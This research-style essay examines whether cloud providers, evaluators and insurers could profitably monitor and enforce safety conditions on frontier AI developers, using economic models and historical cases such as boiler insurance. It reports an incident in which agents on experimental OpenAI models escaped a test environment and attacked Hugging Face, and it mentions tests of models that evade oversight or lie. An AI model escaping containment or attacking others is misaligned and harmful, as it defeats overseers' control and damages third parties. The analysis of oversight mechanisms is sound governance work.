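# Can cloud providers or accredited evaluators profitably monitor and enforce safety conditions on frontier AI developers?

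## Who could impose conditions on a frontier AI developer?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Training and running these models takes data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Several developers rent much of this computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. Developers also let a small number of outside organisations, usually called evaluators, test their models or check their safety practices.

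Cloud providers and accredited evaluators each have something a developer wants, and researchers have proposed oversight roles for both. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud providers should keep records on their largest AI customers, verify some of what those customers do, and in some cases cut off those that break the rules. They mostly have legal duties in mind, with governments setting the rules and providers helping to carry them out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want private auditors to check developers' safety claims against non-public evidence, partly so that the public does not have to rely on governments alone for the expertise. It is a separate question whether providers or evaluators would find this work worth doing for their own benefit, and would continue once it began to cost them money.

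### A missing risk tier

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself. California law requires the largest developers to publish and follow such a document, but they choose what goes in it. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattack; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI systems. Each model would get a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier would have its own safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the accompanying reports contain no tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking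 the law at least three times in the year.

OpenAI says it is "confident" it has complied. It evaluated the models under an older internal document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattack, that framework's highest level. When OpenAI announced the new framework, it said the older one was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Midas Project responds that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment for loss of control.

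It is unclear whether the accusation is true. If a tier is missing from a public report, OpenAI may have skipped the assessment or done it without publishing the result. An outsider can't tell which from the report alone, but someone with access to the company's records could. Suppose OpenAI did skip the assessment, which nobody has shown, and one of its cloud providers or evaluators found out.

The cloud provider could write to OpenAI asking for the missing assessment, refuse to supply more capacity until it arrived, or, most severely, suspend the service. A letter would cost almost nothing, but OpenAI could ignore it. Suspension would put much more pressure on OpenAI, but the provider would forgo a very large customer's payments, might face a claim for breach of contract, and would give a competitor the chance to take over the business.

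An evaluator could raise a concern privately, publish what it knew if its confidentiality terms allowed, or decline to work on the next model. These steps cost little money, but they put the evaluator's access at risk. METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

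A watchdog, not a supplier or an evaluator, raised the alarm after comparing OpenAI's published rules with the company's published reports and noticing a gap.

### What a condition is

A condition is a safety requirement that a developer must meet to keep something it values, such as a service, a certificate, a contract or a legal benefit. Monitoring means gathering evidence on whether the developer meets the condition, and enforcement means penalizing a developer that doesn't. Heim and colleagues use "enforcement" for restricting a customer's access to computing. Here the term also covers actions by evaluators, which have no computing to withhold but can publish their findings or refuse to certify a developer. OpenAI's risk tiers are more than a promise because California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for ignoring its own framework.

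Conditions vary widely in what they require. A security standard requires a developer to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A rule on testing before internal use requires the developer to check a model for dangerous behaviour before its own staff and systems use it, which can be long before any public release. Incident reporting requires the developer to tell someone within a set time when something has gone wrong. A limit on a training run caps the computing that the developer may use on a new model without permission or further checks.

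A party well placed to monitor one condition may be unable to monitor another. Heim and colleagues think that cloud providers already hold most of the information needed to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing the job has used. That information is useful for monitoring a limit on a training run. But without direct access to the customer's code and data, providers cannot confirm that it ran a particular safety test. An evaluator working inside the company therefore looks like a better monitor for a testing condition.

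A duty to report incidents works only once the developer has noticed the incident. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California's attorney general has since sued, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the company's reply that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. By OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that account is right, a reporting duty would have done nothing for those first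 days.

The attack also shows why a testing condition should cover how securely a developer runs its tests. A rule that applied only at public release would not have covered these models, which were still experimental. A rule that only required more internal testing would not have addressed the problem either, because the models got out while OpenAI was testing them.

Many existing commitments are too loose to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Although a low score does not mean a developer is unsafe, it suggests that enforcement would be difficult, because an enforcer has to show that the developer broke a rule, and many of the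 rules are missing or under-specified.

### Who rents from whom

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that rents its computing capacity. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, it gets computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between May and October 2026 it signed a series of agreements with SpaceX to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's Azure as it grew and has since added Oracle, Amazon and others.

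An outside cloud provider has little leverage over Google, Meta or xAI, because they own most of the computing they use. If Google Cloud suspended Google's own AI researchers, one part of the company would be punishing another. In 2024, Heim and colleagues described Meta as supplying computing mainly to itself. Meta has since rented some outside capacity, but it still builds on a very large scale. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has enough chips to rent some to a competitor. Heim and colleagues wanted oversight to cover in-house computing as well, so that a company could not escape it by classing its usage as internal. A legislature could write such a rule, but a cloud provider acting on its own initiative could not apply it to a company that is not its customer.

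Anthropic's case offers mixed evidence on how much leverage a supplier has over a developer that rents computing capacity. The company has built software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which it says makes it less dependent on any single supplier. UA.News also describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners provide the land and power and run the data centres day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself, partly to rely less on suppliers that compete with it. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes the company's statement that customer demand has consistently exceeded the computing it has available. A developer with no spare capacity would be hurt by losing even one supplier until it found a replacement.

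Suppliers also have conflicting interests. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and that Google sells its own AI products. Suspending service would damage a supplier's own investment. If the supplier is also a competitor, outsiders may suspect that safety was a pretext and find it hard to tell whether that suspicion is fair. Anthropic acknowledged in its share offering filing that these overlapping roles can give suppliers incentives that do not fully match its own.

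### Testing, auditing and accreditation

People use "evaluation" for several kinds of work, and the differences matter for enforcement.

In a model test, an evaluator gives a model questions or scenarios and analyses its behaviour, for example whether it can find flaws in software or help someone make a pathogen, and whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it. An audit examines the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They think model tests alone are not enough, because harm can also come from a model the company never releases, from weak information security or from poor management decisions.

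Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, which differ in how deeply the auditor looks. At the first, which corresponds to the best of current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

An accredited evaluator has approval from a public or recognised body to do assessments that count under some law or standard. Accreditation for frontier AI is still largely a proposal. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with tiered certifications, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies.

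OpenAI's missing tiers show how the three kinds of work differ. A model test could measure how readily Astra evades oversight. An auditor would look for the loss-of-control assessment that OpenAI had promised and ask who approved it. If the auditor were accredited, and OpenAI needed the certificate to sell to certain customers or to get some legal protection, the auditor could respond to a bad answer by withholding the certificate, and OpenAI would lose those sales or that protection. But no law yet requires outside evaluation of frontier models, evaluators told NPR. The European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers.

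Developers describe a more modest role for outside assessors. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three uses for them: confirming a developer's own assessments, testing its safety claims by independent methods, and supplying expertise or staff that it lacks. The paper excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance from its scope. In this account, the developer engages the assessor at a time and depth that suit the model, and the assessor has no power to stop a release.

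Most of the established evaluators are nonprofits. METR tests models and investigates incidents. It examined the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, which studies how humans might lose control of AI systems. SecureBio tests for dangerous biological capabilities. Transluce and Palisade Research do related work, while the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute concentrates on standards for auditing. Accenture, a commercial consulting firm, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026, meaning its staff work inside the developer with access much like an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and that Anthropic pays for it. Governments also have testing bodies, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and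 Innovation.

### Three tests

Whether a cloud provider or an evaluator could hold a developer to a condition depends on whether it can detect a breach, can penalize the developer, and would gain by doing so.

A party that fails any one of these will achieve little. The Midas Project could see that the tiers were missing from OpenAI's reports but not why, and its only sanction was publicity. A cloud provider has a much heavier sanction, but it would probably never learn that a customer had skipped a safety assessment, because its billing records and hardware data would look the same either way. An embedded evaluator may well learn of it, but what it can do then depends on its contract with the developer and on whether anyone outside cares about its verdict.

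"Profitably" means different things for different organisations. For a cloud provider, the benefits of monitoring (avoided losses, reassured customers and perhaps some legal protection) must exceed the cost of monitoring plus any revenue it loses by enforcing its conditions. A nonprofit evaluator has no shareholders, but it must still cover its salaries and computing every year without softening its findings to keep its funding or access. For both, the costs and benefits can change between when they announce a condition and when a developer breaks it. A provider might win business by advertising strict safety terms but lose far more by enforcing them against its largest customer, and that customer can work this out too.

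## When does monitoring pay a party that bears only part of the harm?

A developer may doubt that its cloud provider will enforce its safety terms. If one of the developer's models causes a disaster, most of the damage will fall on people who have nothing to do with the provider, but if the provider suspends service to prevent the disaster, it bears the cost of the suspension itself. Economists have studied this mismatch since at least the 1960s, mostly in lobbying, shareholding and banking, and much of what they found applies here.

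### A benefit that everyone shares

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, worked out when a member of a group would pay for something that benefits the whole group. One of his examples is property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. If they win, every owner gets the rebate, including those who paid nothing towards the campaign. Each owner therefore has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free-riding.

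Olson showed that one member will still pay the full cost if its share of the group's total gain exceeds the cost divided by that gain. Suppose a campaign costs $10,000 and would save the owners $100,000 in total. An owner who would receive more than 10% of the saving, as the owner of a vast estate might, comes out ahead by funding the campaign alone.

Even the estate owner will probably buy too little for the group as a whole. In Olson's model, a member keeps spending until the last dollar brings it only a dollar of benefit. A member with a 5% share therefore stops once another dollar would bring the group less than $20 of benefit. The smaller members then add nothing, because the largest has already bought more than they would have bought on their own. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones.

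Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain by paying for the shared benefit alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains enough to do that, but the members are few enough to notice whether the others contribute, and they may succeed if they organise. A "latent" group is so large that one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and nobody contributes without a separate reward or punishment. The people whom an AI disaster might hurt form a latent group. The companies that rent large amounts of computing to frontier developers are few, so they could be an intermediate group or even a privileged one, depending on how much of the harm each would bear.

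Shareholders have the same difficulty. In an example on the legal website FindLaw, an investor owns 0.01% of a company. New managers would be worth $10 million to the company but only $1,000 to this investor, who would have to pay for the campaign to install them. In *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control*, Shleifer and Vishny (1986) modelled a company with one large minority shareholder as well as small ones, and found that having the large shareholder partly solves the problem.

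A cloud provider with a large AI customer somewhat resembles that shareholder, but it risks losing the customer if it imposes discipline, which a shareholder usually doesn't. It is also not clear how much steady supervision large shareholders provide. Zeckhauser and Pound found that the largest gains came when a large shareholder seemed to be trying to take control of the company, and they did not attribute those gains to long-term monitoring. A cloud provider can rarely take over its customer, so it would have to rely on long-term monitoring, for which their evidence is weaker.

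### The monitor's sums

A small model makes the provider's choice easier to see. Let L be the total damage from an incident, p the chance that a breach leads to one, and s the provider's share of the harm. That share might include damage to its own systems, legal claims against it, and the loss of a customer that the incident ruins. The provider's expected loss from a breach is

H = s × p × L.

Monitoring costs c a year and detects a breach with probability d. If the provider detects a breach, it can impose a sanction, which costs the provider K, mostly in lost income. Assume for simplicity that the sanction removes the harm completely. Breaches occur with probability v0 in a year without monitoring and v1 in a year with it.

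By the time the provider finds a breach, it has already spent the money on monitoring. It can impose the sanction and lose K, or do nothing and expect to lose H. If it cares only about its own money, it will impose the sanction only if H is greater than K. Economists call a threat credible if the party making it would still want to carry it out after a breach is found.

The decision to monitor in the first place has to take in everything. Without monitoring, the provider expects to lose v0 × H. With monitoring, it pays c, suffers H from the breaches it misses, and pays K for the ones it catches. So monitoring pays if

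v0 × H > v1 × [(1 − d) × H + d × K] + c.

The numbers in this example are invented. A breach has a 2% chance of causing an incident that does $200 billion of damage. The provider bears 5% of the harm, so its expected loss from a breach, H, is $200 million. There is a 30% chance of a breach each year, whether or not the provider monitors. Monitoring costs $20 million a year and catches half of all breaches. The developer pays the provider $10 billion a year for computing, and 30% of that is profit, so suspending service for a month costs the provider $250 million.

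The provider will not enforce, because a suspension would cost it $250 million and avoid an expected loss of only $200 million. If it won't enforce, it has no reason to spend the $20 million on monitoring. But society's expected loss from the breach is $4 billion, sixteen times what the suspension would cost the provider. A monitor that bore that entire loss would gain about $540 million a year from the same monitoring and suspensions, after paying for both.

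Olson's rule gives the same answer. The suspension costs $250 million and saves everyone together $4 billion, so a provider that receives 5% of the savings would not find it worth paying for alone. It would need a share above 6.25%, or about 9.6% to cover the cost of monitoring as well.

### What would change the answer

The provider could use a lighter sanction, bear more of the harm, or make a binding commitment to enforce. The table gives a worked example of each, showing only the provider's own gains, in millions of dollars a year.

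| Case | H | K | Chance of breach with monitoring | Gain before cost of monitoring | Gain after cost of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month suspension | 200 | 250 | 30% | 0 (no enforcement) | −20 |
| One-week suspension | 200 | 58 | 30% | 21 | 1 |
| One-month suspension, share of harm doubled to 10% | 400 | 250 | 30% | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| One-month suspension, binding commitment | 200 | 250 | 10% | 37.5 | 17.5 |

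The week's suspension barely pays, and only on generous assumptions. If false alarms lead the provider to suspend a compliant developer 5% of the time, expected costs rise by about $2 million a year, which is more than the whole gain. A suspended customer might also take its business elsewhere. A 0.3% chance of losing a year's profit from the contract is enough to wipe out the gain from monitoring. If the chance is about 5%, the provider won't enforce at all, even after it has found a breach.

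Doubling the provider's share of the harm from 5% to 10% also leaves only a thin profit. Doubling the chance of an incident from 2% to 4% instead would have the same effect, because the two affect profit only through their product. Nobody knows the chance of an incident with any precision, so a provider that wants to avoid enforcement can defend a low estimate, while a safety researcher can defend one high enough to reverse the decision.

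The binding commitment does best, even though it makes the provider suspend the developer when it would rather not. Suppose the provider signs a contract to pay an outside party $60 million if it finds a breach and fails to suspend. This raises the average cost of looking away from $200 million to $260 million. Suspending costs $250 million, so the provider suspends. If the developer believes this and breaks the rules less often, say in 10% of years instead of 30%, the provider comes out $17.5 million ahead.

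Each suspension still leaves the provider $50 million worse off than if it had been free to ignore the breach. The provider profits because the commitment deters breaches, so it rarely has to suspend anyone. If the commitment cut the chance of a breach only to 18%, the provider would not recover the cost of monitoring.

A provider with several large AI customers might not need such a contract. If suspending one of them persuaded the others to comply, and that was worth more than $50 million to the provider, it would have a reason to carry out the threat. But there are only a few frontier developers, and some of them own most of their computing hardware, so one provider may not have enough of them as customers for the deterrent effect to be worth that much.

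### How the developer responds

The table leaves the chance of a breach at 30% in the one-week case, but a developer that expects a week's suspension ought to be more careful. If the chance fell to 20%, the provider's yearly gain would rise from about $1 million to about $14 million.

Successful deterrence can weaken the provider's incentive to keep monitoring. Suppose the chance of a breach falls to 10%. If the provider assumes it will stay there with or without monitoring, it expects another year of monitoring to cost $20 million and save it only about $7 million. So it cuts the budget, the developer notices, and breaches become more common until monitoring is worth paying for again.

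Game theorists study this cycle with a model called the inspection game. A developer chooses whether to comply and a monitor chooses whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice. A developer that breaks the rule gains g if the monitor doesn't inspect and loses P, the penalty net of any gain, if it does. The monitor pays c for an inspection and gains b if it finds a breach, where b is larger than c. For now, assume that an inspection always finds a breach if there is one.

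No fixed pair of choices can last. If the monitor always inspected, the developer would comply, and inspecting would be a waste of money. If it never inspected, the developer would break the rule, and inspecting would become worthwhile. The stable outcome is for each side to be unpredictable, in proportions that leave the other with no better option. The developer is indifferent between complying and not when the monitor inspects with probability

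g / (g + P).

The monitor is indifferent between inspecting and not when the developer breaks the rule with probability

c / b.

The penalty doesn't appear in the second expression. If the developer would save $30 million by skipping some safety work and lose $90 million if an inspection found out, the monitor inspects 25% of the time. If the penalty triples to $270 million, the monitor inspects only 10% of the time, but safety doesn't improve because the developer breaks the rule exactly as often as before.

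This result is easy to misuse. It doesn't follow that penalties are useless, because it depends on the monitor being free to cut its inspections whenever the developer behaves better. If the monitor had committed itself to inspecting 30% of the time, a developer facing the $90 million penalty would do better to comply. A higher penalty would then be a real help, because the monitor could keep the developer in line with fewer inspections. (An inspection that catches only half of all breaches has to happen twice as often to have the same effect.)

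A longer suspension hurts the provider as well as the developer. In the running example, inspection catches half of all breaches, so the provider's benefit from inspecting a developer that has broken the rule is half of (H − K). With a five-day suspension, this benefit is about $79 million and the stable chance of a breach is about 25%. With a ten-day suspension, the benefit falls to about $59 million and the chance of a breach rises to 34%. So if five days would have been enough to remove the harm, doubling the suspension makes breaches more common. For a provider that cannot commit itself, the best sanction costs the provider little for each dollar it costs the developer.

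Developers can also respond by becoming less open. In *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm*, Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997) argue that tight control by shareholders has a drawback even when each use of it is efficient, because managers who expect interference show less initiative and invest less in things that a contract can't specify. According to a discussion-paper version, the best size for a large shareholder's stake balances the gains from monitoring against the loss of initiative.

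Some of the most useful safety work is hard to write into a contract. A developer's engineers may investigate an odd result when no rule requires it, write down frankly what they think went wrong, and tell the provider before being asked. They will do less of this if their records might lead to a suspension, and less still if the provider sells competing models. In the one-week case, the provider catches half of all breaches. If the developer became more guarded and this share fell to 45% as a result, monitoring would no longer pay.

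Burkart and his co-authors wrote about managers and shareholders, and we can't tell from their argument how large this effect would be for AI developers. But the argument suggests that a monitor should state in advance what it may look at, what it may do with the findings, and which problems a developer can report without punishment.

### Waiting for someone else to do it

So far we have considered only one monitor. Large developers often rent from several providers, and every provider benefits if one of them prevents a disaster. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this kind of situation the volunteer's dilemma. One volunteer is enough to help everyone, but volunteering is a burden, so each person would prefer that someone else did it.

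Suppose that each provider would gain b if at least one of them monitored, and that monitoring costs c, which is half of b. They cannot consult each other. A provider that monitors gets b − c for certain. A provider that waits gets the full b, unless all the others wait too. If there are N providers and each waits with probability x, the chance that all the others wait is x multiplied by itself N − 1 times. Monitoring and waiting are equally attractive when

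x^(N−1) = c / b.

Adding potential monitors makes it less likely that anyone monitors. With two providers, each has a 50% chance of waiting for the other to monitor, so there is a 25% chance that nobody does. With five, each has an 84% chance of waiting, and the chance that nobody monitors rises to 42%.

Olson considered a similar case, a group in which every member would gain even if it paid the full cost itself, but each refuses because it expects another member to pay. He thought it unlikely that everyone would make this mistake permanently. That is reasonable for a lobbying group, which can try again next year, but less reassuring for a developer's suppliers, because even a temporary mistake can do harm if it lasts until a dangerous model is running.

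Real providers also differ in size and can talk to each other. They could agree that the one hosting the largest training runs will monitor and the others will share the cost. Suppose two providers each bear 5% of the harm, and only one of them would have to suspend the developer. Together they bear 10%, as in the table, so monitoring is profitable. But their joint gain is only $2.5 million a year, before the cost of negotiating and running the arrangement.

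The provider with the most at stake will also find it hard to get the others to share the cost. Olson pointed out that it can threaten to do less unless they contribute, but it would suffer more than they would if it carried out the threat, so they have good reason not to believe it.

A competitor that takes on the suspended customer's work can undermine monitoring more than a free-rider can. The developer would then carry on as before, and the first provider would have spent K without reducing the harm. In the one-week case, a suspension has to remove at least 96% of the expected harm for monitoring to pay. That may be possible when computing capacity is so scarce that the developer can't find another provider. It is very unlikely when another provider has spare capacity and is willing to sell it.

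### Paying an evaluator to look

An evaluator could do the monitoring once on everyone's behalf. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, shows why this is attractive with a simplified version of his 1984 model of banks. A business needs $1 million, and 10,000 investors have $100 each to lend. Checking on the business costs $200. If every investor did so, they would spend $2 million to monitor a $1 million loan. If none did, they would have to rely on a contract that shuts the business down whenever it fails to pay in full, even if it has a good excuse. The business would then have to pay 31.25% interest to make up for the risk.

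A banker could check on behalf of all the investors, but the investors can't see whether the banker is doing the work. In Diamond's solution, the banker promises them a fixed return, keeps whatever is left over, and loses everything if the bank doesn't pay. This achieves nothing if the bank makes only one loan, because the bank fails whenever the borrower does. With two independent loans, the bank fails only when both borrowers fail, which happens 4% of the time in his example, and the interest rate falls to 18.875%.

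The banker spends $400 to monitor both loans and has an expected payoff of $122,000. Competition can't remove this surplus, because monitoring adds to the banker's return only when exactly one of the two loans goes wrong. The interest rate has to be high enough to leave the banker something in that case, and the same rate leaves much more when both borrowers pay. The surplus shrinks with more loans, and a perfectly diversified bank would earn only enough to cover the cost of monitoring.

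An evaluator that reports to cloud providers, insurers and the public can avoid the same kind of duplication, but they will find it harder to tell whether it has done its job. Diamond's depositors soon find out if the bank can't pay them, whereas a careless evaluator could approve a dangerous model and still look competent, because in the invented example a breach leads to disaster only one time in fifty. The evaluator also can't spread its work over hundreds of developers, because there are few at the frontier, and losing one as a client could matter a great deal to it.

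A small share of the harm won't give a party much reason to monitor. Suppose an evaluator bears 0.001% of the damage from an incident, so its expected loss from a breach is $40,000. If speaking up would cost it a $1 million contract, it has no financial reason to do so. Fees and reputation have to provide the motive that a party with a large stake gets from its own expected losses.

A flat fee can cover an evaluator's staff costs, but it doesn't reward the evaluator for monitoring carefully. Holmstrom and Tirole (1997), in *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector*, calculate how much of a monitor's pay must depend on the result. In their model, a monitor can spend c to stop a borrower from choosing the project that most tempts it to slack, but nobody else can verify the spending. If monitoring raises the chance of success by Δp, the monitor must receive at least c/Δp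 when the project succeeds, or it will do better by not monitoring.

When disasters are rare, monitoring pays for itself only if the evaluator would lose a very large sum in an incident. Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million and there is a 30% chance that the developer has breached a safety condition. The evaluator catches half of breaches, the cloud provider acts on every finding, and an uncaught breach has a 2% chance of causing an incident. The evaluation then lowers the chance of an incident by 0.3 percentage points (30% × 50% × 2%), so an incident would have to cost the evaluator about $670 million ($2 million ÷ 0.3%) for it to break even. A nonprofit that has to raise money for salaries every year has far less than that to lose.

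The evaluator needs much less at stake if somebody checks its work before anything goes wrong. Suppose an overseer repeats a sample of its tests, and careless work has a 20% greater chance of being exposed than careful work. The evaluator then needs only $10 million at stake, perhaps in future fees or the value of its accreditation. This is a strong argument for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and his co-authors propose. It is harder to say whether reputation is enough when the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, and the experience of other inspectors is a better guide to that than this model.

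### Investments and losses beyond the monitor's assets

In Holmstrom and Tirole's model, monitors do their job because they earn a return when the business succeeds. They also have to invest in the business, but only because the return is generous enough that they compete for it by putting in their own money. On this account, having a monitor put more money into an AI developer would not by itself give it a reason to monitor.

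The return on an investment gives the right incentive in their model because a business succeeds more often when its managers behave. But an investment in an AI developer might also pay off because the developer skipped its safety checks and released an AI model early. A suspension would also lower the value of the provider's investment.

Owning shares in the developer makes a provider more willing to enforce only if a suspension would barely reduce their value. Suppose the provider in the running example owns $50 billion of these shares, and an incident would halve their value. With a 2% chance of an incident, the shares add $500 million to the provider's expected loss from a breach. But if news of a suspension would cut the share price by 1%, they also add $500 million to the cost of enforcement, and the provider is no more willing to act than it would be without them. If the price would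 fall by 2%, owning the shares makes enforcement less likely.

A monitor also cannot lose more than its assets. The formula for H assumes that the provider will pay its full share of the harm, however large the disaster. In the running example, that share is $10 billion if an incident occurs, which a very large company might be able to absorb. A smaller provider with $3 billion in assets would lose everything and go bankrupt, and those it owed would bear the rest. Its expected loss from a breach is therefore $60 million, compared with $200 million for a provider that could pay in full. A week's suspension costs $58 million, so the threat to suspend is only just credible, and the provider gains far less from monitoring than it spends on it.

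The limit also removes the extra incentive that a larger disaster should create. At a 5% share, the smaller provider loses everything it has, $3 billion, once total damage reaches $60 billion. A worse breach that threatened $2 trillion of damage with the same 2% chance would give it no more reason to spend money on prevention.

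## When have large suppliers, buyers and insurers policed other companies?

A monitor that bears much of the harm, and can act without losing much money, will probably keep monitoring. Boiler insurers have been in roughly that position since the mid-1800s. Card networks, clothing brands and activist investors have also policed other companies, with different things at stake and mixed results.

### Insurers that paid for the explosions

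By the 1840s, British factories were running thousands of high-pressure steam boilers, and many of the people in charge of them had little idea how they worked. Some put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives 104 recorded explosions in the 1840s, which killed 209 people, and 483 in the 1860s, which killed 710. Better records and the spread of steam power explain part of the increase. Parliament had passed laws covering boilers on trains and passenger steamships, but factory inspectors had no power to order repairs to dangerous boilers.

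Private boiler inspection started in Manchester in 1854, when factory owners subscribed to an association whose engineers checked their boilers, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. The association did not at first insure its members against explosions. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, thinks this may have prompted the founding in 1859 of the first company to sell inspection and insurance together. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. According to the company, now called HSB, its founders reasoned that insurance would give owners an incentive to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection.

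German businesses did something similar after a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the first TÜV to this association. TÜV organisations now inspect and certify many other things, including vehicles and medical devices.

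According to Fitch, writing in 1916, a factory with two boilers might have bought $4,000 of cover for $40 a year in Hartford's early days. If an inspector found a dangerous crack, Hartford could decline to insure the boiler until the owner repaired it. Refusing would cost Hartford at most the $40 premium, while an explosion could cost it $4,000. On these figures, refusing made financial sense once the chance of a total loss that year rose above 1%.

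Refusing cover also protected the insurer more reliably than it protected the people who worked beside the boiler, because it ended the insurer's exposure at once, even if the owner ignored the advice and kept the boiler running.

By 1916, inspection took about half of all premium income. Fitch says that it reduced claims, and that an insurer that spent less on it risked a proportionally larger rise in losses. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors found about 1.7 million defects and classed about 184,000 of them as dangerous. We can't infer from these counts how many explosions the inspectors prevented, because many of the boilers with dangerous defects might have run for years without exploding.

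Insurers covered more of the harm over time. Early policies covered only the boiler, the machinery and the buildings. Later ones also covered the owner's liability for deaths and injuries, which became more important as American states passed workers' compensation laws. In 1905 an explosion in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. An early policy on that factory would not have covered the deaths.

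Boiler inspection has lasted partly because it benefits owners. Fitch points out that a manufacturer would rather avoid an explosion than be paid after one. The law has since given owners another reason to buy insurance. Most American states accept the insurer's inspection in place of their own, according to *How Boiler Insurance and Inspections Work Together*, from the trade site Boiler Connection. Buying insurance there also meets the owner's legal duty to have the boiler inspected.

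Voluntary inspection missed many boilers. The Manchester association could inspect only its members' boilers, and owners who allowed bricks on the safety valve probably didn't want to join. Explosions in Britain killed 617 people between 1864 and 1874, well after the association had started work.

### Card networks and Pornhub

Visa and Mastercard rarely deal with merchants directly. A merchant's bank connects it to the card network. Visa's *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* (2022) says the company requires these banks to attest that their merchants meet its standards. The network therefore doesn't have to inspect every shop and website itself, but it depends on what the banks find out.

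The networks' rules on data security work through the same banks. Merchants that handle card numbers have to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the networks share, so they can't escape it by switching from Visa to Mastercard. The card industry has its own financial reason to keep these rules, because fraud with stolen card numbers costs the banks that issue the cards a lot of money.

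Visa had much less financial reason to look closely at Pornhub, a pornography website then owned by MindGeek. Visa's rules prohibited payments for child sexual abuse material and for sexual content involving people who had not consented. But when such videos appeared on the site, the harm fell on the people in them.

In December 2020 *The New York Times* reported on abuse videos on Pornhub. Visa and Mastercard blocked payments to the site on 10 December, according to Fortune's *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020). Pornhub responded by removing all videos from unverified uploaders and overhauling its moderation, Vice reported. The block also cut off the income of performers who sold their own legal videos there.

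The networks got a large website to change its practices very quickly, but they then eased the pressure on its owner, MindGeek. According to a 2022 court ruling quoted by Vice, Visa later restored payments for MindGeek's premium sites and for advertising on all its sites. Payments for the sites with user uploads otherwise remained blocked.

The ruling came in a lawsuit that a woman had filed in 2021 over videos of her at age 14. A federal judge refused to dismiss the claims against Visa. Fox Business' *Lawsuit accusing Pornhub parent Mindgeek of monetizing child pornography can move forward* notes that he had to assume her allegations were true to decide this, so he did not find that Visa had done wrong. Both networks still suspended MindGeek's advertising business within days. Mastercard said that the ruling had alerted it to advertising revenue "outside of our view", Payments Dive reported.

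In September 2025 another judge dismissed all the claims against Visa, though he allowed the plaintiff to revise some of them. He reasoned that continuing to do business with a company after seeing warning signs does not amount to conspiring with it, according to Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025). In July 2026 the same judge let a federal trafficking claim and a California unfair-competition claim go ahead. The plaintiffs had strengthened their allegations by then, according to Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026). Visa also faces 14 related cases.

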